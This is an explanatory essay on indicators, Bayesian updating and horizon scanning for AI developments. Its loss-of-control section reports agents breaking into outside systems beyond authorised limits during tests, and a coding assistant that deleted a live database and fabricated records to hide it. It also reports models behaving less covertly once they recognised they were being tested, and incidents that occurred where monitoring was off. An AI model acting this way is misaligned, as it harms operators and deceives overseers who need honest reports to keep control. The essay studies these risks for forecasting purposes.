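# Leading Indicators, Signposts and Horizon Scanning for AI Developments

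## What an indicator is and when it should change a forecast

An indicator is something people choose in advance to watch because a change in it would alter the probability of some larger development. Economists watch new orders and housing permits for signs of a recession, intelligence analysts watch troop movements for signs of an attack, and water managers watch river flows and sea levels to time their investments. Horizon scanning complements this with a systematic search for early signs of developments that nobody has yet put on a list. Both have a long record outside AI. According to The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, the economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled a list of business-cycle indicators in the 1930s. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) dates the American effort to track signs of coming attacks to about the time of the Berlin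 blockade in 1948. Researchers, companies and governments now apply such methods to AI.

They do so because nobody can observe a development before it happens, and some developments in AI may leave little time to react afterwards. One example is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, from picking research ideas to writing code and analysing experiments. It could speed up dangerous capabilities along with useful ones and leave people with a poorer understanding of what their own laboratories produce. Waiting for proof is a bad policy here because, as Grabo wrote, a warning is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late". People can instead decide what they would expect to see along the way. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 such metrics, including test scores,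 the number of researchers a company employs, and the share of its research spending that goes on computing.

### Some AI vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Chan and colleagues list several benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and PaperBench, in which an AI system tries to replicate published research.

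*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If developers reach a fixed benchmark score with half the compute they needed a year earlier, Chan and colleagues count that as a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, and the model may finish much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons from results on tasks of many different lengths. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter, since models fail more often as tasks get longer. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues gave the most advanced model a horizon of 1 hour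 and 10 minutes at 80% success, which would be longer at 50%.

### Indicators, signposts and triggers

Grabo, who worked at the US National Indications Center, insisted on distinguishing indicators from indications, which people in the trade often confused. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and it goes on a list of things to watch for. An *indication* is information that somebody is actually taking the step. For automated AI research, one indicator is the share of a company's research work that an AI system carries most of the way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already provided a matching indication by reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.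 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

The term *signpost* comes from planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, defines it as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". A signpost is an indicator that planners attach to an assumption that may fail within the period their plan covers, or to a choice between possible futures. For example, if a company's safety plan assumes that its staff check the code AI systems write, the number of human review comments per line of code is a reasonable signpost. Bodkin and colleagues found that this rate had fallen in leading open-source AI projects while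 the volume of code grew. For someone whose plans don't depend on human review, the same statistic is only an indicator.

Dewar and colleagues treat the threshold as part of the signpost. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018), a study of Dutch planning for climate change, separates the two: the signpost is what planners track, and a *trigger* is the critical value at which they should act. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger for AI research. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to answer without AI assistance, and a failing grade would halt the work until those people could show that they understood it. This proposal sets both the critical value and the response in advance, while Anthropic's 26% figure has neither. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor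 OpenAI has proposed a level of its automation metrics at which limits would begin. Choosing such a level is hard, and some researchers doubt that it can work at all. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk behind it.

The terms "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" come from economics. Coincident indicators, such as employment, production and sales, define the business cycle. Leading indicators, such as new orders and stock prices, tend to turn before it, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn after it. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* treats the coincident index as the target that the leading index is supposed to forecast, so calling a measure "leading" requires first naming what it leads.

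If the target is the amount of AI research that AI systems do in practice, scores on tests of AI research tasks are a leading indicator, since companies can only hand over work that the systems are able to do. The share of work that Claude leads is a coincident indicator. The rate of defects that turn up later in AI-generated research is a lagging indicator, but it is still useful. The Conference Board argues that a late, fast rise in a lagging series can expose an imbalance that has been building for some time.

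Researchers disagree about this sorting. Chan and colleagues describe capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI systems *could* automate AI research, while Bodkin and colleagues call the same tests lagging proxies for how much they *have* automated. Separating the two targets resolves only part of the disagreement, because companies use their frontier models internally before releasing them. By the time an outsider reads a model's published score, the model may have been doing research for weeks or months.

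### How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and in its odds form the arithmetic is short. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described trials of the rule at the CIA, where he was an analyst. He wrote it as

R = P × L

P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. Zlotnick calls L the diagnosticity of the evidence. If foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2.

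Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI systems will do most of the research at some leading AI company within three years. A company then reports that its AI system took a research project from idea to result without help. The forecaster judges such a report four times as likely if this automation is on its way as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The result would be the same whether the forecaster put the chances of such a report in the two cases at 80% and 20% or at 8% and 2%.

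Suppose the news is a record score on a coding benchmark, and the forecaster thinks the record would have been broken by now in either world. L is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the forecast stays at 20%. This holds even if the score is astonishing and widely reported, because the formula has no term for how striking an observation is.

Evidence can also look stronger while becoming less diagnostic. In Zlotnick's example, a large power threatens a small neighbour with propaganda and military alerts, then moves troops to the border. The troops look decisive in hindsight, but an analyst at the time had already ruled out the idea that the large power meant no harm. The only serious alternative to invasion was heavy pressure just short of it, and troops would move in either case, so L was about 1. Something similar may be happening with AI-written code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report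 that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. This is powerful evidence against the view that AI is of little use to researchers, but very weak evidence against the now more serious alternative, that AI writes the code while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

A second indicator helps if it is *conditionally independent* of the first, meaning that whichever hypothesis is true, the first observation makes the second neither more nor less likely. If the forecaster at 50% sees an independent indication with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If the second item is a newspaper article about the company's report, the forecast should stay at 50%, because once the report exists the article is equally likely under both hypotheses. Counting it as new evidence would wrongly raise the forecast to 80%.

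| Evidence, starting from 20% | Calculation in odds | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| One indication with a ratio of 4 | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| One indication with a ratio of 1 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 20% |
| Two independent indications, each with a ratio of 4 | 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| One indication with a ratio of 4, plus a repeat of it | 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1 | 50% |

In practice, most pairs of indicators partly overlap. Two coding benchmarks test much the same skill, and if both take their problems from public websites, both may overstate the ability of a model that was trained on those problems. A benchmark score pairs better with, say, evidence that a company is using a larger share of its computing to run AI systems for its own research. Chan and colleagues want people to read their metrics together because each has different weaknesses. Pherson Associates, in *Indicators* (2012), a set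 of training slides for analysts, advise checking any list for redundancy and dropping indicators that fit several futures equally well.

The absence of an indicator can also be evidence. Grabo counted it as a possible indication, as when troops gather but nobody requisitions extra transport. If an indicator has an 80% chance of appearing under the hypothesis and a 20% chance under its rival, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, and lowers a 20% forecast to about 6%. This holds only if observers would have seen the indicator had it appeared, which is doubtful for much of what happens inside AI companies.

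An indicator is much less informative when its source is unreliable. Suppose the indicator still has an 80% chance of appearing under the hypothesis and a 20% chance under its rival, but the source is wrong a quarter of the time, whether or not the indicator has appeared. The probability of a positive report is then 65% under the hypothesis and 35% under its rival. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and a positive report raises the forecast from 20% to 32% instead of 50%. Zlotnick also noted that analysts judge a source partly by whether they already believe what it reports. In 1962, those who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba found it easy to discount refugees who claimed to have seen them.

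Two more of Zlotnick's cautions carry over to AI. First, evidence becomes less relevant over time, because a hypothesis about current policy is a slightly different hypothesis a month later. Second, some evidence affects the outcome instead of reflecting it. President Kennedy's public warnings about missiles in Cuba were more likely if missiles were coming, so applying the rule mechanically would have raised the estimated odds of missiles, even though Kennedy meant the warnings to lower them. Similarly, a chief executive's announcement of a date for an automated AI researcher may reflect progress inside the company, and it may also attract the money and staff that bring the date closer. For such cases, Zlotnick suggested asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before the announcement, and using the answer as the likelihood ratio.

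### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

People who watch an indicator for long enough can score it. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends a scheme that grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar. The event either happens or doesn't, and the alarm either sounds or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. The invented numbers below cover 100 periods, and the event occurs in 20 of them.

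| | Event happens (20 periods) | No event (80 periods) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: 16 | False alarm: 16 |
| **No alarm** | Miss: 4 | Correct silence: 64 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real events that the alarm signalled, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of uneventful periods in which it sounded, 16 of 80, or 20%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the alarm's likelihood ratio, 4. Of the 32 alarms, 16 were right, so the probability of an event given an alarm is 50%, as in the worked example.

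McClelland warns against judging a detector by the percentage of calls it gets right, because that figure depends on how common the event is. This alarm is right in 80 periods out of 100, but so is a person who never sounds an alarm. When events are rarer, the same hit and false-alarm rates make each alarm much less trustworthy. With 5 events in 100 periods, there would be 4 hits and 19 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more events but also causes more false alarms, and the right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

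The table is hard to fill in for AI. Nobody has 100 periods of automated AI research to count, so the rates have to come from judgement or looser comparisons. Military warning had a milder form of the same problem. Grabo found only a dozen or so crises in twenty years that were worth studying as warning problems, and most analysts had worked on one or two.

### Lead time

*Lead time* is the time between a signal and the event it warns of. An indicator with an excellent hit rate can still be worthless if its signal comes too late. Grabo required a warning to leave policymakers time for a considered decision and commanders time for essential preparations, so one that came minutes before an attack would count as a failure.

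Haasnoot and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the time an action needs before it takes effect, including the time to study and prepare it. Planners need both numbers, because a warning is only useful for actions that can take effect in the time it gives. If an indicator moves six months before a dangerous capability appears, a company that can halt a training run within a day has plenty of time, but a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and staff a regulator does not. The legislature should either look for an earlier indicator or begin preparing without waiting for a warning.

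Haasnoot and colleagues observe that signposts near the source of a change, such as global temperature, often move sooner than measures of actual harm, such as flood damage, but convince the responsible authorities less easily. They would use a mixture, responding to weak early signals with cheap steps such as further research and waiting for stronger signals before taking expensive measures.

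## Building an indicator list: the warning method of intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies began drawing up indicator lists in about 1948, at first treating the communist countries as one bloc. In the 1950s analysts added lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, and after Moscow and Beijing split they wrote separate ones for the Soviet Union and China. The National Indications Center, an interagency staff, supported the Watch Committee, which from 1950 to 1975 assessed the threat of attack. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote for the committee throughout that period, described the method in a classified 1972 handbook and later in a condensed public version, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

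In a warning judgement, as Grabo describes it, analysts tell policymakers whether there is a threat they should know about and how probable it is. Analysts reach this judgement by reasoning about the indications, and neither a longer list nor consensus guarantees a better one. In several crises, a minority within each agency held the most accurate view, and bringing in more people tended to weaken it.

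A warning also has to reach somebody who acts on it. In late October 1950 American forces in Korea ran into Chinese units and took prisoners. On 15 November an interagency committee gave what Grabo considers substantial, if not very loud, warning that China would intervene on a large scale. Commanders did not halt their advance or prepare defences, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

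### From hypotheses to a watch list

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes a technique called "indicators or signposts of change". Analysts write down competing hypotheses, list the events they would expect under each, and check the lists regularly. Grabo gives more detailed advice on making a list usable.

Analysts start with hypotheses, which should include any they are reluctant to believe. In 1950, according to Grabo, experts on China were the most resistant to the idea that China would enter the Korean War, and in 1962 Soviet specialists were the least willing to believe that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba.

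Analysts then ask what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. They can draw on what any country must do before it attacks, what a particular country's military doctrine prescribes, and what that country did in its last crisis. Each item needs to be specific enough to check. Cold War analysts broke "mobilisation" down into a dozen or more separate actions, such as requisitioning trucks, that a collector in the field could look for. Similarly, "more automation" of AI research is too vague to check, but an auditor could find out whether a company still requires a person to approve each large training run.

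Each item needs a rating for observability, diagnosticity and timeliness:

- *Observability* is the chance that somebody would see the event if it happened. Grabo kept items that collectors would probably miss, because one might come to light by luck.
- *Diagnosticity* is the likelihood ratio between the hypotheses, and expense is a good guide to it. Threats are cheap, so a government may issue them whether or not it means to fight. Calling up half a million reservists is a costly way to bluff.
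- *Timeliness* is whether the event would give enough lead time. Agencies once sorted their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but real crises didn't fit the categories. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in May, while the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

Somebody then has to collect the information, and the Cold War lists worked badly for this. Collectors kept the list in a safe, if they had received it, and almost never got a question about a specific item on it. Grabo thought short lists for a single city or area would serve collectors better.

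Finally, analysts review the list on a schedule and log each observation under the date of the event, not the date of the report. Grabo rated this chronology above every other warning tool because it could show that preparations analysts learned of months apart had begun at about the same time.

The CIA primer's last step is its weakest, because analysts pick the most likely hypothesis by counting the indicators that have changed, which gives a worthless indicator the same weight as a good one. Heuer and Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010) adds a check before monitoring begins. Analysts rate how likely each indicator is to appear under each hypothesis, from highly likely to highly unlikely, and discard those that don't distinguish between the hypotheses.

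### A worked matrix

Suppose analysts want to know who will do the research at leading AI companies in three years. Under the *automation* hypothesis, AI systems do most of it. Under the *assistance* hypothesis, AI systems are powerful tools, but people still choose the questions and judge the answers. The invented figures below give the chance of each event within the next year.

| Candidate indicator | Chance under automation | Chance under assistance | Likelihood ratio | Can outsiders see it? | Decision |
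|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sets a record on a public coding benchmark | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | Yes | Drop |
| Leading companies spend more on data centres | 90% | 85% | 1.1 | Yes | Drop |
| A chief executive announces that an automated researcher is near | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | Yes | Drop |
| Outside reviewers accept several AI-run research projects that no person corrected | 50% | 10% | 5 | Yes | Keep |
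| A company stops requiring human approval of its AI systems' experiments | 60% | 15% | 4 | Rarely | Keep, and arrange access |

The benchmark record, the spending and the announcement come off the list because both hypotheses predict them. A company would buy more chips whether it planned to sell AI assistance to customers or to automate its own research.

Suppose a year passes in which all three of those events happen but the reviewers accept no projects. The three events together raise the probability of automation from 20% to only about 23%, even on the generous assumption that they are independent. The absence of accepted projects had a 50% chance under automation and a 90% chance under assistance, so it multiplies the odds by 50/90 and lowers the probability to about 14%. An analyst who only counted indicators would see three out of five and might conclude that automation was on its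 way. The approval rule affects the forecast only if somebody can find out about it.

Analysts should keep the dropped items on file in case the question changes. For example, if they add *stagnation*, and a new benchmark record has only a 20% chance under it, a record would be nearly five times as likely under automation.

### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has applied the warning method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They drew on four closed-door meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two crisis simulations, and proposed seven indicators:

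- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems, to get round human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond authorised limits.
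- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an objective that gave the right results in training but gives wrong or harmful ones in new situations.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over a period of use.

The warning levels describe how far these behaviours have spread and how serious they have become.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
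| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, High | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; more frequent or sophisticated behaviour |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that undermines safety mechanisms |
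| 5, Emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

The February report matched eleven documented cases, most of them from research, to the indicators and took no formal position on the present level. Its summary claims that all seven indicators had appeared, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put none of the cases under unauthorised resource acquisition.

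Cases of that kind came to light in the summer. During a test by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions by agents from both companies. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found unauthorised resource acquisition in all three sets of incidents and placed them at Level 2.

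The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. This calmer-sounding finding is compatible with IST's assessment because IST grades behaviour that has already occurred, while the safety report grades what systems can do.

### Do the indicators discriminate or accumulate?

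The indicators mostly accumulate, and the scheme is ambiguous even as a way of counting them. One of the February cases concerned a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and fabricated records that hid the damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. In August, IST also found three indicators in the most serious British case, in which an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. Three indicators in one case is a criterion for Level 4. IST could reply that the Level 4 criteria must all be met and that the incidents were not widespread. But the table joins its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so one careful reader could place the same events at Level 2 and another at Level 4.

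A bigger problem is that IST names no rival hypotheses. The summer's incidents are strong evidence against the view that loss of control is science fiction, which the February report set out to rebut. They are much weaker evidence on the question that now divides specialists. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes two readings of the incidents. Many people in AI safety see a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and expect it to worsen as agents become more capable. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. We would expect agents to break out of badly secured tests under either reading, so the break-ins have a likelihood ratio near 1 between them. The essay takes a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident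 but that controlling more capable agents will take further investment.

IST's August analysis provides the basis for a better test. In every incident, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. IST also judged that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, not any broader goal. If the security reading is right, such incidents should become rare once companies fix those conditions, whereas if the alignment reading is right, some should continue, with agents finding ways around good monitoring. One incident at a company that had fixed all three would therefore be more informative than several more like July's.

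Rates would also help, because a raw count of incidents will tend to rise as companies run more agents, whichever reading is right. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 23,500.

All seven indicators describe AI systems, not the people and procedures that are supposed to control them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues for tracking both, because delays in monitoring or intervention can make an otherwise sound safeguard ineffective.

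Researchers also disagree about what the indicators should warn of. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the UN's scientific panel on AI uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. Its "deviation" category covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the threshold American agencies use for a national-level event. A series of clever deceptions that did little damage would remain a deviation on this scale but could reach Level 3 on IST's.

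### Deception, old lists and thin evidence

Grabo presumed that an adversary would try to hide its preparations. In 1961 Western agencies believed they had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, which made them too confident that any plan would leak. The agencies were still surprised when East Germany closed the border inside the city. They had analysed the available indications carefully, but these pointed to a less drastic measure, closing access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany.

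AI companies can withhold results too, and their models may behave differently when tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. The models often recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and this awareness reduced their covert behaviour. A clean result from such a test is therefore weak evidence. IST proposes monitoring systems continuously after release. Grabo's preference for preparations that require substantial resources suggests also watching things that are hard to fake, such as where a company's computing power goes.

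Lists also tend to fit the last crisis. American agencies refined their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Grabo valued such real cases above any amount of theory. But she warned that each crisis brings actions nobody had listed, and that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the items on a comprehensive list. The incidents of 2026 suggest obvious additions to IST's list, such as missing monitoring and open internet connections, but the next failure may involve neither. Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning." She thought the most useful part might be writing the list, since this forces analysts to work out how an adversary would prepare.

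The evidence that structured methods make analysts more accurate is thin. Grabo claimed that indications analysis had a demonstrably good record, including correct forecasts of both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention in 1950, but she gives no false-alarm rate. She also conceded that routine reports of a normal situation are usually right because things are normal about 95% of the time, regardless of what analysts know.

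*Anticipating Surprise* cites one experiment, by Robert Folker in 2000, in which analysts weighed competing hypotheses in two well-documented scenarios. Those familiar with structured methods had an advantage. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a less encouraging trial of the technique, which scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. The researchers randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or work without it. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might increase inconsistency and error.

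The analysts trained in the technique also skipped some of its steps, so defenders can say that the trial tested a careless version of the method. Critics can answer that agencies will probably apply it carelessly too. Grabo made the more modest claim that almost any procedure, with or without a formula, would help if it made people examine each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, because this would keep them from ignoring inconvenient facts and unpopular ideas.

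## Horizon scanning: looking for developments that no list contains

An indicator list can only cover developments that somebody has imagined. Bayes' rule has the same limit, because it moves probability between hypotheses and can't give any to one that nobody has written down. Horizon scanning is a way to find the missing hypotheses. GO-Science, the British government's science office, says in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* that scans should look beyond the current parliamentary term so that policymakers can prepare.

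Conservationists took up horizon scanning after biofuels surprised them. President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union adopted similar policies. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) notes that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Researchers had developed the technology decades earlier, and farmers were already growing biofuel crops commercially before politicians began to promote them, but no conservationist was looking at energy policy for threats to wildlife.

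### Ansoff's weak signals

Companies had faced the same problem in the 1970s. Most of the firms caught out by that decade's oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, according to *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975). Commentators had blamed crises at large firms since the 1950s on a lack of such systems. The management scholar Igor Ansoff argued that ordinary planning needs fairly complete information, and by the time a company has it there may be too little time left to respond.

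Ansoff proposed starting with partial information and matching the response to it. He distinguished five stages of knowledge and three kinds of response: becoming more aware, becoming more flexible, and acting directly. A company can direct each response outwards, at its market, or inwards, at its own organisation, which gives six strategies. The table applies this scheme to an invented translation agency.

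| What managers know | The agency's position | A proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is some threat or opportunity | Software may hurt the business somehow | Ask one person to follow the subject |
| 2. Its source | The threat comes from AI language models | Avoid long leases and single-client dependence |
| 3. Its nature, size and timing, roughly | Clients will stop sending routine manuals within about three years | Train staff for legal and medical work |
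| 4. The possible responses | The agency could specialise, or sell checking of machine translations | Launch one or both services |
| 5. The outcome | Managers can forecast the profit from each service | Use ordinary planning |

Signal strength here depends on what managers know. The same news can be a weak signal to the agency's owner and a strong one to an engineer who understands the software. Signal strength differs from diagnosticity because at stage 1 there may be no hypothesis specific enough for anyone to calculate a likelihood ratio.

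Organisations could waste a lot of money investigating weak signals if too few of them reveal real threats. If a first look at a signal costs £10,000 and early notice of a real threat saves £2 million, looking pays as long as more than one signal in 200 reveals a real threat. Nobody knows in advance what the fraction will be, which is a good reason to keep first responses cheap.

Another difficulty is how to define a weak signal. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, adopt the futurist Michel Godet's definition, a barely perceptible factor of change that "will constitute a strong trend in the future". By this definition a weak signal can never be a false alarm, because a factor that doesn't lead to a strong trend doesn't count as one. People can only use the concept in real time if it also includes factors that lead nowhere.

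### Three filters

Ansoff also asked why organisations ignore signals that reach them. In a later book, which Ilmola and Kuusi summarise, he described three filters between the outside world and a decision:

- The *surveillance filter* consists of the methods an organisation uses to collect information. A company that reads only its competitors' accounts won't learn about a new technology in a university laboratory.
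- The *mentality filter* consists of the beliefs that people use to decide whether information makes sense. The China experts who misjudged Korea in 1950 are an example.
- The *power filter* operates when managers who would lose importance if a signal were right neglect or delay it.

More data helps with only the first of these obstacles. If the managers responsible for an AI company's next release decide whether an odd result reported by its safety team merits attention, a better dashboard won't help much.

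Ilmola and Kuusi add that a filter has a width, the variety of signals it lets through, and a depth, the detail in which people analyse them. They proposed that open questions widen a filter, several rounds of argument deepen it, and group discussion deepens but narrows it, because groups tend to settle on a shared interpretation. They tested this at a global energy company in 2004, where employees submitted observations anonymously and then each judged the relevance of 40 randomly chosen ones. They concluded that the question and the method of scanning had a major effect on what came through, but they tested only one company, which was looking for ways to grow.

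*Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) argues that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they lack good ways to amplify them. Amplifying a signal means gathering more evidence and getting somebody senior to look at it, and the mentality and power filters do the most damage at this stage.

### A scan from start to finish

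Official guides treat scanning as the beginning of a longer process. GO-Science's *Futures Toolkit* lists it among the tools for finding out what is changing, and puts scenarios and similar tools under a separate heading about what the changes mean. A typical scan has five steps: gather observations, filter them, group related ones, score them, and pass the results to somebody who can act. GO-Science offers officials a template for recording what they find and encourages them to adapt it. It is also developing a web application that will show civil servants its data and analysis on emerging technologies.

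The annual conservation scans, which Bill Sutherland of the University of Cambridge has led since 2009, are unusually well documented. They use a modified Delphi method, in which experts score issues privately, discuss them and score them again. These are the numbers from Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*:

| Step | What the 26 participants and organisers did | Issues left |
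|---|---|---|
| Gather | Consulted about 700 people; each participant submitted two to five issues | 96 |
| Filter and merge | Removed six issues that were out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates | 88 |
| Score privately | Scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact, then dropped or replaced some of the leading ones | 35 |
| Discuss and score again | Debated each issue at a workshop in September 2025 and rescored it | 15 |

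The organisers took several steps to control bias. They gave participants the list in one of three orders, so that tired scorers would not always be judging the same issues. Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues submitted by someone else. The organisers converted scores to ranks and used the median, which limits the influence of any one enthusiast or sceptic. If five people rank an issue 10th, 12th, 15th, 18th and 80th, its mean rank is 27 but its median is 15.

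The organisers filtered strictly for novelty. They queried three issues because more than 55% of participants had already heard of them, and excluded the six submissions about shifts in government funding because these shifts were already happening and widely discussed. A reader who treated the final 15 as the greatest threats to wildlife would therefore neglect the well-known ones.

Three of the 15 concern AI: small models that run on cheap battery-powered devices, chips that compute with light, and "digital twins", which are detailed computer simulations of real systems. The panel identified consequences that tracking model capabilities would not reveal. A battery-powered sensor that identifies birdsong on the spot may keep its conclusion and discard the recording, so later scientists could not check the identification. Optical chips would use less energy per calculation, but wider use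 of AI could increase its total environmental impact.

Clustering plays a small part in this scan because the organisers merge only near-duplicates before scoring. A fuller version could also identify issues that matter in combination. In their closing discussion, Sutherland and colleagues point out that cheap models and low-power chips could together make it affordable to monitor wildlife over large areas, which separate scores for each issue don't capture. But a cluster with a broad title like "AI and the environment" is too vague to act on. Sutherland and Ockendon found that the most successful issues were specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

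The last step is the hardest to evaluate. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* sorts its issues by how far society agrees about them and how much scientific certainty a response needs, which gives officials some idea of whether to commission research or start a public discussion. The global scan mostly reaches decision-makers through a journal article. It raised the environmental effects of nanosilver in 2010, and a European Commission scientific committee published an opinion on the substance in 2014, but the committee could have learned of the problem elsewhere.

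### How well scans have predicted

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the first scan's 15 topics ten years later in *Ten Years On*. Using scientific literature and news coverage, they judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. They also found that the share of 12 conservation organisations working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six.

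Eleven topics out of 15 is 73%, but calculating a hit rate would require a list of everything that became important to conservation between 2009 and 2019, including whatever the panel missed. The review also has no comparison group. Many subjects attract more papers and news stories over a decade, so some of the 15 would probably have grown even if the panel had chosen carelessly. Scoring the issues that the panel rejected would give a fair comparison, and the organisers already have lists of them. The sample is also small, so a 95% confidence interval around 11 out of 15 runs from about 48% to 89%.

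The review by Sutherland and colleagues found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics that ten years of scans identified. This is reassuring for anyone worried that panels simply promote their own specialities. But the finding doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, since people can only submit what they or their contacts have noticed. The organisers also say they have struggled to find participants who understand the wide range of new technologies.

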